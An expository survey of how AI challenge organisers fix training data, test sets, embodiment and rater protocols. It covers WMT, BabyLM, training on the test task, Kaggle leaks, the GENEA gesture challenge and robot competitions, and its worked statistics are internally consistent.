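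The difference between a group's open and closed scores combines the effect of extra data with the effect of adaptation, because in the open run systems also had information about which sentences came from the same speaker and could adjust to a voice as they went along. Kubala and colleagues advise comparing different groups' systems only on the closed hub runs. They warn that in the other tests, a reader could unknowingly compare a system whose language model uses pairs of words with one that uses triples.

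Machine translation now uses a much looser kind of closed condition. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a general translation task each year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams could enter any of 30 language pairs. The WMT rules (2025) let teams in the "constrained" track use any data or model with a suitable open licence, if the final system had fewer than 20 billion parameters. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) states that those teams also had to release their models. All other systems counted as unconstrained, including any whose developers had not disclosed how they trained them.

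These rules let other researchers rebuild an entry, but they don't give the entries the same training data. One team may start from a model trained on much more Czech text than another team's model. The organisers expect teams to build on existing models. For its next general task, WMT (2026) offered a tutorial on fine-tuning Hunyuan, a language model from Tencent. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

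Some of WMT's smaller tasks fix the starting model. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on shrinking large models, where every team in the constrained track had to start from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Another WMT task, on translation and question answering in Slavic languages, required models from the Qwen 2.5 family with at most 3 billion parameters. When every team starts from the same model, nobody needs to know what that model was trained on, because all the entries start with the same knowledge. But the method that works best on Gemma may not work best on other models.

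BabyLM, a challenge for small language models, limits the number of training words instead. Its organisers want to find out how much a model can learn from roughly as much language as a person encounters while growing up. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces two standard tracks, with limits of 100 million and 10 million words, and a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The BabyLM Challenge (2026) website supplies datasets of both sizes, from which the organisers have removed toxic text.

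*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that models may go through the text up to ten times, but teams can use as much computing power as they like. A team with more hardware can therefore train a larger model on the same words. Among systems trained on 10 million words and judged on language tasks, the 2025 winner gained its advantage from its training procedure. It learned by filling in hidden words, and it changed which words it hid as training went on.

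When the training text is fixed, researchers can test a single design choice. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) follows the 2026 rules to study tokenisation, the way a model splits words into pieces. Most models use a fixed set of splits, but the paper tests models that learn the splits during training. The experiment compared two network designs with and without this change, using the 100-million-word dataset, and averaged the scores on six tests. Random guessing would average 42.9.

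| Network design | Fixed splits | Learned splits |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-2 | 50.6 | 50.8 |

Learned splits raised DeBERTa's score by more than 4 points but made almost no difference to GPT-2's average. With them, GPT-2 did better on a grammar test and worse on several other tests. Every version was trained on the same text, so differences in data cannot explain this pattern.

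A word limit is harder to enforce when a model can learn from another model. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, the 2025 round introduced a track in which small models received feedback from larger "teacher" models. A teacher trained on billions of words can pass on some of what it learned, even if the student's training data stays within the limit. In 2026 the organisers dropped the separate track and made interaction part of the standard tracks.

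### When nobody knows what a model has seen

Organisers have less control over training data when entries build on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data and then adapted by others to particular tasks. Most of the training is over before the challenge begins, and the developers of many recent models have not published the data they used. The organisers can give every team the same 18 hours of examples, but one team's model may already have been trained on the task.

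*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes training on the test questions, which everyone agrees is wrong, from training on the same type of task, which need not involve cheating. Some developers add questions and answers to their training text. Others try several mixtures of data and keep the one that does best on popular benchmarks. Both are reasonable ways to build a useful model, but they make it hard to compare that model with one whose developers did neither.

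To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to report such practices more often. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*C* is the computing power used for the original training, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

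Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose lead disappeared.

As a check, they tried to reproduce the gap using only older models. They gave copies of these models task training and compared them with the originals. The copies led by about as much as the newer models had, and this lead also disappeared when both groups received further task training.

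| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal task training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with task training over older models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further training for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the extra training, models that had used more computing power still scored higher, and computing power predicted the scores even better than before, so the training doesn't seem to have simply made all models alike. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation for the original gap. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, in which a program checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, a large lead appeared, which suggests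 that the newer models were better prepared for that format.

They therefore recommend giving every model the same task training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation data, leaving 1,464 trained models.

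They then measured how well the benchmarks agreed about which models were better, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average for pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. If there are no ties, an average of 0.76 means two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, up from 76%. The biggest disagreements had therefore come partly from differences in preparation.

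The method has practical limits, most of which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It makes testing more expensive, many benchmarks come without training data, and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models. They also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve, so the agreement they report applies to benchmarks on which the extra training worked. Unlike ordinary testing, the method estimates how good a model could become at a task. That helps someone who plans to adapt the model, but the score without extra training is more useful to someone who wants to use it as it is.

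Equal training also requires someone to choose the training data, and that choice can affect the results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics test, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset.

Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without being told the answers. It answers each question many times and receives a reward when an answer matches the majority. With this method, the choice of the first example changed the score by less than 1%. Wang and Heckel then compared a 7-billion-parameter model with versions that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions had originally led by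 27 points on average, and the lead almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on the test questions defeats the purpose of a test. They let models practise on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the scores were almost the same. In a challenge, however, the organisers would have to do this training themselves, because teams could not be trusted with the questions for that long.

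GENEA needs this fix less because its systems learn to gesture from the same motion data, so their task training is already equal. This holds only as long as the ban on outside motion data works.

### Held-out tests and how they leak

Organisers hold out a test set so that systems cannot score well by repeating answers they have already seen. A test leaks when a system can get information about the answers that it would not have in real use. The information can come from the test itself or from something the organisers overlooked.

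Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, has had many such leaks. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work for Kaggle, collected examples from more than a decade of its competitions. They want researchers to pay more attention to Kaggle's results, but they are candid about what went wrong.

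In one competition, teams had to find simulated alien signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files with and without signals in separate batches and forgotten to reset the time stamps, so teams could tell which files contained a signal from when they were saved. The recordings also had a less obvious fault. The organisers had matched the average strength of the fake signals to the background, but their code stored the signals with fewer digits of precision. The difference was tiny, but it was enough to separate the two kinds of file, so a system could get an excellent score without being useful to astronomers.

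Shuffling the data can also cause a leak. In a competition on predicting how fast AI programs run, teams had to rank running times in five sets of data. The organisers shuffled two of the sets with the same random seed, the number that determines the shuffled order. Teams found they could improve their scores by applying the order of one set to the other.

The third case, an earthquake prediction challenge, involved information from outside the competition. The test data had already appeared in a research paper, which included a graph and some summary statistics. A few teams found the paper and used it to raise their scores. A reader of the ranking could not have distinguished this from a better prediction method.

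Leaks may be a greater danger than the more familiar problem of teams tuning their systems to a test through repeated attempts. Rankings on Kaggle's public test data, where teams can see their scores and try again, closely matched the rankings on hidden data, according to earlier research cited by Sculley and colleagues, who had expected a worse match.

As a precaution, organizers can keep the test inputs secret as well as the answers. In some Kaggle competitions, teams submit their code, and Kaggle runs it on a computer with no network connection. Gowda and colleagues also run the entries themselves in the WMT compression task. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test for generative AI as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a company's model, although this makes it harder for others to reproduce the results.

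The safest test is one whose answers do not exist yet. In one competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that biologists had not yet studied in the laboratory. The organisers waited months for new findings and then scored the predictions against them. For the Konwinski Prize, which tests whether AI systems can fix software, the organisers froze the entries for three months and tested them on problems that programmers had reported in the meantime. This approach also deals with undisclosed training data, because no model can have learned an answer that nobody knew. However, organisers have to wait for their results, and not every task produces new answers on its own.

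### Why GENEA hid the clips

GENEA's organisers do not run the teams' code, so they have to send out the test speech for teams to generate motion from, and they can keep only the recorded motion secret. The ban on outside motion helps keep that motion secret. The organisers describe Talking With Hands as publicly available, so without the ban a team might have looked for the missing recordings in the original release.

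Even without those recordings, a team could have an animator improve its results by hand, for example by smoothing out a jerky arm movement or adding a well-timed gesture. The rules forbid this because the challenge is meant to test systems that work unattended, but the organisers cannot watch the teams work.

Hiding the choice of clips makes this kind of cheating much less worthwhile, because a team would have to polish all of its motion to be sure of improving the clips that raters see. In 2020 the rated clips added up to a third of the motion that teams had to submit. In 2023 the raters watched 41 clips averaging nine seconds, or about 15% of the core test material.

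Another reason Kucherenko and colleagues asked for long stretches of motion was to encourage systems that stay stable over time. Many systems generate each pose from the one before, so small errors can build up until the character drifts into an odd posture. If teams knew which ten seconds counted, they could restart their system just before each clip and hide the problem.

Because the test clips are secret, only the organisers choose them, and their choices can affect the results. In 2023 Kucherenko and colleagues published their selection criteria. Clips had to consist of more or less complete phrases and could not include passages where the dataset's creators had silenced a name to protect someone's privacy. The recorded human motion could not contain obvious capture errors, such as the whole body shaking, so the human reference would not lose marks for faults in the equipment. No entry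 had a higher median for human-likeness than the human reference that year, whereas GestureMaster had narrowly beaten it in 2022. The entries had also changed, so the cleaner clips may not be the reason.

The organisers also chose only passages in which the animated person was the main speaker. The 2023 scores for human-likeness and for fit to the character's own speech therefore provide little evidence of how the systems behave while listening, even though 2023 was the first year the systems could take the partner into account.

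## Fixing the body: avatar, renderer or robot

A gesture system outputs joint rotations, which raters can't judge until a character performs them. A system's embodiment is the body that displays or carries out its output. On a screen, the embodiment includes the skeleton, the character's shape and surface, the camera position and the renderer (the software that draws the picture). For a robot, it is the machine itself, with its motors and sensors.

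Results are hard to compare between papers that use different bodies, because the same joint rotations look different on each. An arm that passes through the chest is an obvious fault on a solid character but not on a stick figure, which has no solid chest. *From Audio to Photoreal Embodiment* (Ng, Romero and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier experiments on this. In one, people found it harder to tell real movement from artificial on a skeleton than on a textured character, and harder still when only points marked the body. In the other, viewers were less likely to notice large errors in facial movement on a cartoon-like character than on one with human skin.

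A mediocre system shown on a stick figure may therefore score as well as a better one shown on a realistic character. Nagy and colleagues add that the characters in published papers differ in artistic style and even apparent personality.

### From motion file to video

GENEA's organisers deal with this by turning every team's motion into video themselves. In 2022 the process had four steps:

1. The organisers put all the recordings on one skeleton. They also moved and turned each speaker so that, on average over a recording, everyone stood in the same spot and faced the same way.
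2. Each team's system wrote its motion to a BVH file, a common animation format that lists the position of the hips and the rotation of every joint, frame by frame.
3. The team could send this file to the organisers' server, which applied the rotations to the avatar in Blender, a free 3D animation program, and returned a video from a fixed camera.
4. After the deadline, the organisers cut the chosen passages out of the final files and ran them through the same software for the raters.

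In 2020 the organisers kept the previews small because sixteen teams shared one server. By 2023 they gave teams the code to run on their own computers.

Open access to the renderer matters because some faults are hard to see in a file of numbers. A team that previews its motion and sees a hand sink into the avatar's hip can correct its system before the deadline. Without previews, teams with experienced animators would have an advantage unrelated to how well their systems gesture. But previews also let teams tune their motion to one character, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the systems would work on another.

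A shared skeleton can also suit some systems better than others. The benchmark by Nagy and colleagues uses a human body model called SMPL-X. DiffuseStyleGesture represents the body differently, so its developers had to convert its output, which Nagy and colleagues acknowledge may have made the motion look worse. The system came last for realism, and the benchmark cannot show how much the conversion contributed.

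### Hands, faces and feet

In 2020 GENEA's avatar had 69 joints, but only 15 of them moved. Because they had no usable finger data, the organisers froze the hands in a lightly cupped pose for every condition, including the human reference.

For the 2022 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues used an avatar with 56 joints, including fingers. Because the recordings came from several people, the team made the avatar gender-neutral and gave it a simple shape like a social robot's. They left out the eyes and mouth because the systems did not generate gaze, lip movements or facial expressions, and because they wanted raters to concentrate on the body. Some raters disliked this and asked for a proper face. Kucherenko and colleagues kept the same avatar in 2023, when the videos could show two avatars in conversation.

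Nagy and colleagues used a more realistic avatar, which takes on each speaker's body shape and has hair, clothes and varied skin tones. But it wears a white mask, because their dataset, BEAT2, has no gaze data and its lip movements don't match the speech well.

The camera cuts off the feet in both designs. Generated characters often slide across the floor or sink into it, and raters notice this quickly. Nagy and colleagues argue that such faults would overshadow differences in gesturing, and that software can potentially correct them afterwards. Leaving out the feet makes sense for a test of gestures, but a game developer would still have to fix them before using these systems, and the scores don't measure how much work that would take.

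### Two tiers in 2022

The 2022 organisers were unsure whether a gesture test should include the legs, so they ran the challenge in two tiers. In the full-body tier, the whole character could move, including around the room, and the camera showed most of the legs. In the upper-body tier, everything from the hips down stayed in one fixed pose, and a closer camera cropped the picture just below the hips so that the hands were always in view.

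Kucherenko and colleagues give reasons for having both a full-body and an upper-body tier. People use their whole bodies in conversation, and full-body motion is harder to generate, so a system that can do it should also handle the upper body alone. But it is debatable whether leg movements accompany speech the way gestures do. People often shift their feet in response to the person they are talking to, and the 2022 systems had no data about that person. Moving legs might also distract raters from the gestures. The upper-body tier was closer to what GENEA and other researchers had tested before.

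Teams could enter either tier or both, and each tier received eight entries. These are the median human-likeness ratings for some of the conditions that appeared in both:

| | Full body | Upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 70 | 63 |
| GestureMaster | 71 | 69 |
| Forgerons | 53 | 48 |
| DeepMotion | 46 | 53 |
| Text-only baseline | 27.5 | 36 |

The human reference scored seven points lower with frozen legs, although the motion came from the same recordings. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that when a person is walking and shifting their weight, their upper body can look odd above motionless legs. The text-only baseline scored higher in the tier with frozen legs. It kept its legs still in both tiers, so it may have stood out less when every other character's legs were also still.

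Forgerons and DeepMotion swapped places in the ranking between the two tiers. The difference in body may have caused this, but the rules also allowed teams to submit different motion in each tier, and different groups of raters judged the two tiers. Either of these could also explain the swap. The organisers planned to use only full-body motion in later challenges.

### Experiments on the body itself

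Ng and colleagues, mostly from a Meta laboratory that develops photorealistic avatars, tested the effect of realism directly. They had built a system that generates face, body and hand motion from the audio of a conversation. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, watched pairs of videos, picked the one whose motion seemed more plausible for the audio, and indicated whether their preference was slight or strong. One version of the test showed all the motion on an untextured mesh, and the other showed it on photorealistic avatars of the people recorded.

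On both the mesh and the realistic avatar, about 70% of raters preferred the new system to LDA, the strongest earlier system in the comparison. The realistic avatar mainly made their preferences stronger. The choice of body mattered more when the new system was compared with recorded human motion. The system was competitive with the recordings on the mesh, but 43% of raters strongly preferred the recordings on the realistic avatar. Testing only on the mesh would have made the system seem much closer to human motion than it looked on the realistic avatar.

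Ng and colleagues conclude that photorealism is essential for judging conversational motion accurately, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. It compared only one pair of systems, and raters preferred the same one on either body. The realistic avatars also added skin, eyes and fine facial detail together, so it is unclear which of these helped raters see the difference. If it was mostly the face, a realistic avatar would help GENEA less, because its systems don't generate facial motion. Most challenge organisers also couldn't afford to record people with large multi-camera rigs and train a separate renderer for each, as Ng and colleagues did for four people.

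In *Gesture Evaluation in Virtual Reality*, Werner, Beskow and Deichler (2025) took the motion files of the three GENEA 2023 entries ranked highest for human-likeness, along with the human reference, and put them on avatars in a virtual office. Thirty raters watched the clips both on an ordinary screen and through a virtual-reality headset, and the researchers alternated which came first. In each setting, a rater scored 36 clips from 1 to 5: twelve for how natural the motion looked, twelve for how well it fitted the speech and twelve for how well it fitted the other person's behaviour. This produced 2,160 ratings. Deichler and Beskow had helped build SG, one of the three entries.

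| | Screen | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.48 | 3.61 |
| SG | 3.46 | 3.62 |
| SF | 2.93 | 3.06 |
| SJ | 2.58 | 2.69 |

The headset raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.24, a small but statistically significant difference. Every condition gained between 0.11 and 0.16, so the three entries stayed in the same order. They had ranked similarly in most of the challenge's own tests, which used a different scene and different raters. SG gained slightly more than the recordings did, so these averages don't support Werner and colleagues' suggestion that virtual reality made the human qualities of the recorded motion more evident.

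The study is small, as Werner and colleagues point out. Half the raters were 25 or younger, nearly all were Northern European, and most had little or no experience with virtual reality. Since 83% of the raters preferred the headset, enjoyment alone may have raised the scores. The three entries were also already fairly far apart, so an effect too small to reorder them could still reorder the middle of a challenge ranking, where entries may be only a point or two apart on a 100-point scale.

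The raters' comments suggest that the camera angle matters too. In the first part of the test, a single avatar faced them, while in the other two parts they saw a pair of avatars from the side. Many said an arm passing through the body was easier to spot from the front.

### A plain body or a detailed one

Organisers have to choose between a plain body, which hides differences between systems, and a detailed one, which introduces differences of its own. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledge that their faceless avatar made it easier for systems to match human motion. Part of GestureMaster's success in 2022 may therefore be due to the avatar's lack of detail. They write that the artificial systems' shortcomings might have been clearer if the avatar had shown gaze and facial expression.

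An avatar's face has to move, and someone has to decide how. If the organisers animate it with the same software for every entry, raters will judge that software along with the gestures, and its expressions may suit some entries better than others. If the teams animate it, each score reflects both the gestures and the facial animation, and readers can't tell which caused a low score. A realistic character also has an apparent age, sex and temperament, so sweeping gestures that look natural on one character may look theatrical on another. Kucherenko and colleagues recommend adding such features one at a time, so that researchers can tell which ones affect the results.

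Suppose one system produces ordinary arm motion but unusually good finger motion: it counts off points, pinches the air to suggest something tiny and points at imaginary objects. A rival produces slightly smoother arm motion and no finger motion. Raters prefer the rival on the 2020 avatar because that avatar's hands are permanently cupped, so only the arm motion is visible. They might prefer the first system by a wide margin on an avatar with working fingers. The ranking depends on this interaction between system and body, and a company that wants a virtual sign-language tutor would make a bad choice if it relied on the 2020 avatar's ranking.

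The 2022 avatar had working fingers, but five of the ten teams kept them still. Two of those teams, Forgerons and DeepMotion, between them took second and third place among the entries in both tiers. Kucherenko and colleagues infer that finger motion may be especially hard to make natural. If so, a team can score better by keeping the fingers still than by moving them clumsily, and a good score does not mean that its system can use the whole body.

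### When the body is a robot

Robotics researchers face the same problem, but with differences in motors, sensors and wear rather than in renderers. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in household tasks, gives every team an identical simulated robot, which does not wear out. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot as a Galaxea R1Pro with a mobile base, a four-joint torso, two seven-joint arms with grippers, and three cameras. Teams also receive 200 demonstrations of each task, performed by people operating the robot by remote control. A robot scores 1 for completing a task, and otherwise scores the fraction of the task's goals it achieved.

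The contest has kept the same robot between years but changed other conditions. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), a report on the second-placed entry of 2026, the organisers raised the number of tasks from 50 to 100 and the number of simulated homes from three to seven. They also cut the time limit from twice to one and a half times the average for human operators.

Teams using the same robot can still choose how to control it. A team could control the four torso joints separately, but Larchenko and colleagues gave their system only two torso commands. They had noticed that the remote controls never moved the joints independently. One control bent the torso along a fixed path and another tilted it. Using two commands kept the system out of postures that never appeared in the demonstrations.

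Larchenko's team won in 2025. *Openpi Comet* (2025), a rival team's report, describes that team's result as a very close second. Both teams built on the same pretrained robot model, π0.5, so the top two entries shared a starting point as well as a body and a set of demonstrations. The common body was less useful for separating systems on the hardest tasks, because they all did poorly. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) lists the scores of the five top entries on six tasks that had given teams trouble. The winner averaged 8.2%, and another of the five scored zero on all six.

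In 2026 Larchenko and colleagues compared two controllers on the same robot. On 14 tasks, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, operated the robot by writing code and calling tools for seeing and moving. It averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the model the team had trained on the demonstrations. Differences in hardware cannot explain the gap. Selection probably explains some of it, because the team had picked those tasks after the agent did better on them in trials. The submitted entry, which included only part of the agent's results, scored 0.446 overall and came ninth.

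Systems that do well in a simulator sometimes do worse on real machines, because a simulator copies the world imperfectly. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) compared systems on real robots. The practical obstacles they list are reproducing the lighting and the layout of objects, maintaining the machines and allowing for manufacturing differences between them. To deal with these, they fixed the type of robot and left nearly everything else open. Seven universities used the same model of arm and gripper, with a camera on the wrist and one or more beside the robot. Evaluators at each site could choose any scene and any task.

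In each comparison, an evaluator ran two anonymous control systems one after the other on the same robot, from closely matched starting positions, and judged which did better. A loose joint or badly placed camera therefore affected both systems. This removes most of the confounding, although a weak gripper could still put a system that relies on a firm hold at a disadvantage.

The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven systems. To check the resulting ranking, Atreya and colleagues also ran every system on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs, and used the complete results as a reference. The paired comparisons produced a ranking closer to this reference than a conventional evaluation did with a fixed set of tasks at a central site. For robots meant to work anywhere, testing in varied scenes was evidently more useful than controlling a few scenes more tightly. All seven systems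 ran on one kind of arm, so their ranking might differ on another.

RoboCup, an international robotics competition best known for its football matches, has the longest experience with a common physical body. Teams in its Standard Platform League all used the NAO, a small humanoid robot, and competed on software, but their robots were not quite identical. HTWK Robots (2025), a team from Leipzig, had owned its NAOs for many years, and a joint may move differently after hundreds of falls. Still, better hardware can hardly explain the long success of B-Human, which DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes as a twelve-time world champion.

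The league kept the NAO for more than 17 years, and eventually the robot limited what teams could show. HTWK Robots complained that the robot's motors, sensors and computing power could not keep up with modern learning methods. B-Human's *Open Research Challenge* called the platform exhausted, especially for research on movement, and noted that the manufacturer no longer existed. It argued that a stronger robot could kick the ball off the ground. A team with excellent software for such kicks could not demonstrate it on the NAO.

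RoboCup decided to merge the league with one of its other humanoid leagues by 2026. RoboCup's *Newsletter #1* listed eligible robots from several manufacturers, including the NAO, so the rules no longer required a single body. But all 16 teams in the division that succeeded the old league used the same new robot, the Booster K1. This may change, as RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi said in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* that she expected a mix of different robots. Once teams bring different robots, spectators will again have to ask whether a team won because of its software or its hardware.

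## Fixing the evaluation: what raters see and are asked

Organisers can evaluate every entry in the same way and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose they ask raters how well each character's gestures fit its speech, and raters give higher marks to whichever motion looks more natural. The scores then partly measure how natural the motion looks, and hiring more raters would make them more precise without correcting this.

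The first GENEA Challenge had this problem. Its organisers and their collaborators have since redesigned the test of fit three times, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, each time to correct a weakness in the previous version.

### Sliders and silent clips

Kucherenko and colleagues adapted the side-by-side sliders of the 2020 challenge from a standard method for comparing audio quality. Each rater worked through ten pages of up to eight videos each. Labels divided the scale into five equal parts, from "Bad" to "Excellent". Raters could return to a video and change its score after watching the others. This makes the scores easier to compare, because a strict rater is strict with every condition on the page.

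Raters in the human-likeness study answered the question "How human-like does the gesture motion appear?" The clips were silent because raters' reactions to a speaker's voice or words can change how they judge movement. In an earlier experiment that Kucherenko and colleagues cite, people who were supposed to judge how two characters responded to each other's movements based their ratings on the words instead. The organisers have kept the clips silent ever since. In 2023 they also removed the numbers from the sliders, to make it clearer to raters that the scale is only for ranking clips.

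Online raters can earn their fee without watching, so the organisers hid three attention checks among each rater's videos. A message on the screen or a synthetic voice told the rater to set the slider to a certain number, and anyone more than 3 points off failed. The organisers avoided numbers that sound alike, such as 13 and 30. They excluded 23 people who failed a check in the human-likeness study and 40 in the appropriateness study. These checks can't detect a rater who watches carefully but judges the wrong quality.

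The appropriateness study, where the clips had sound, carried that risk. The organisers asked raters "How appropriate are the gestures for the speech?" and told them to disregard the quality of the motion.

### Human gestures with the wrong speech

One of the conditions in 2020, the actor's recorded motion with speech from another moment, showed whether raters had managed to do so. These are the median ratings for seven of the nine conditions:

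| | Human-likeness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Human motion, own speech | 72 | 81 |
| Human motion, wrong speech | same clips | 56 |
| Entry SC | 57 | 50 |
| Entry SD | 60 | 49 |
| Entry SE | 49 | 47 |
| Text-only baseline | 55 | 38 |
| Entry SA | 38 | 35 |

The organisers had included the mismatched recordings to set a low baseline for appropriateness, but raters scored them above every entry. A program that ignored the speech and played random clips of the actor would therefore have come first.

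The ratings still partly reflected how well the clips fit the speech, since the same human clips scored 25 points lower with the wrong speech. The text-only baseline came third of the seven artificial systems for human-likeness but second to last for appropriateness. Raters seem to have combined the two qualities, and a reader can't tell how much each contributed to a particular score.

Another possible explanation is that human gestures suit many different sentences. Kucherenko and colleagues note that mismatched motion did worse in earlier research on other data, perhaps because those recordings contained more pauses. A mismatch is obvious when a character waves its arms during a silence. The actor in the 2020 data may have paused too rarely for raters to see this often.

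The organisers later found a correlation of 0.51 between the average human-likeness and average appropriateness ratings of the motion clips in the 2020 data. This alone does not prove that one rating influenced the other, since a good system may be good at both. The mismatched recordings are stronger evidence because the organisers had deliberately broken the link between motion and speech in them.

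### Comparing each system with itself

For the 2022 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues stopped asking raters to ignore the quality of the motion and instead tried to make it equal by using mismatching on every condition. Raters saw two videos with the same speech and motion from the same system, but in one of them the system had generated the motion for a different passage of speech. Raters chose the video whose motion better matched the speech "both in terms of rhythm and intonation and in terms of meaning", or answered that the two were equal.

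To make the mismatched videos, the organisers shuffled the motion among the 48 test clips so that none of it stayed with its own speech. They then lengthened or shortened each piece of motion to fit its new speech by moving its end point, leaving the start at the beginning of a phrase.

A system that ignores the speech should score 50% on this test, however natural its motion looks. So should the mismatched recordings that had beaten every entry in 2020. To calculate a score, the organisers split the ties equally between the two videos. For the human reference in the full-body tier, raters chose the matched video 590 times and the mismatched one 163 times, and called them equal 138 times:

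(590 + 138/2) / (590 + 138 + 163) = 659 / 891 = 74.0%

In the upper-body tier the human reference scored 75.4%. Entries and baselines scored between 51.5% and 60.5% across the two tiers, or 1.5 to 10.5 points above chance. Here are some of the full-body results:

| | Median human-likeness | Matched motion preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 70 | 74.0% |
| GestureMaster | 71 | 57.1% |
| Forgerons | 53 | 53.0% |
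| Entry FSH | 36 | 60.5% |
| Text-only baseline | 27.5 | 51.6% |

GestureMaster's motion looked slightly more human than the recordings, but its score for fit to the speech was much closer to chance than to the human score. FSH had the best fit of any entry, although its motion looked much less natural. The 2020 method would probably have hidden this, because the low quality of FSH's motion would have lowered its rating for fit.

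Kucherenko and colleagues consider 75% a good score for real human gestures, although it is what we would expect if raters could recognise the right video half the time and guessed the rest of the time. The two videos may look alike at first, because both show the character gesturing as an active speaker and both pieces of motion begin at the start of a phrase. In some earlier studies, people had struggled to tell matched from mismatched motion at all.

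The redesign also weakened the link between the human-likeness and appropriateness measures. The organisers correlated each motion clip's average human-likeness with how often raters chose it in the appropriateness test, whether it was in the matched or the mismatched video. The correlation was 0.26 in the full-body tier and 0.32 in the upper-body tier, compared with 0.51 in 2020. Some connection remained because a system's output varies in quality from clip to clip, and raters still tended to choose the better-looking one.

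This remaining preference should not favour any system on average, because each clip appeared once with its own speech and once with someone else's. If raters liked a clip for its smoothness, it gained votes in both pairings. Those votes were unrelated to how well the clip fitted the speech, so they would have pulled every score towards 50% and made real differences harder to detect.

The organisers say the change replaced a precise but biased method with a less precise, less biased one. In the full-body tier, they found statistically significant differences in human-likeness for 40 of the 45 pairs of conditions, but differences in appropriateness for only 13. The new test also required about twice as many raters, because a rater who watched two videos gave one answer instead of two.

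How ties are counted can also change the ranking. The entry USL had the lowest human-likeness in the upper-body tier, with a median of 22, and raters called its two videos equal in 548 of 989 answers. With the ties split, it scored 56.2%, the third-highest score among the artificial systems. If the organisers had left the ties out, it would have scored 282 out of 441, or 64%, and come first. Kucherenko and colleagues suspect that systems with many ties simply move too little, since a character that stood still would get only ties. Splitting the ties keeps such a system from scoring high on a few visible gestures.

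### Five answers instead of three

Raters in 2022 could not indicate how strong their preference was. For 2023, Kucherenko and colleagues let them say whether one video was slightly or clearly better, which made five possible answers, including a tie. They scored each answer from −2, for a clear preference for the mismatched video, to 2, for a clear preference for the matched one. The average of these values is the mean appropriateness score, which is 0 at chance level.

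Entry SG had the best score of the twelve entries. This is how the organisers' counts produce it:

| Answer | Value | SG: count | SG: value × count | Human: count | Human: value × count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched clearly better | 2 | 531 | 1,062 | 755 | 1,510 |
| Matched slightly better | 1 | 486 | 486 | 452 | 452 |
| Equal | 0 | 201 | 0 | 185 | 0 |
| Mismatched slightly better | −1 | 330 | −330 | 217 | −217 |
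| Mismatched clearly better | −2 | 259 | −518 | 157 | −314 |
| Total | | 1,807 | 700 | 1,766 | 1,431 |

SG scored 0.39 (700 / 1,807), and the human reference scored 0.81 (1,431 / 1,766). The next-best entry scored 0.27, and two entries were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Under the 2022 method, SG would have scored 62% and the human reference 74%.

SG also came close to the human reference for human-likeness, with a median of 69 against 71. Motion can therefore be both human-like and appropriate, though the two often did not go together. The second most human-like entry, SF, had a median human-likeness of 65 but an appropriateness score of only 0.20, the same as a baseline with a median human-likeness of 43.

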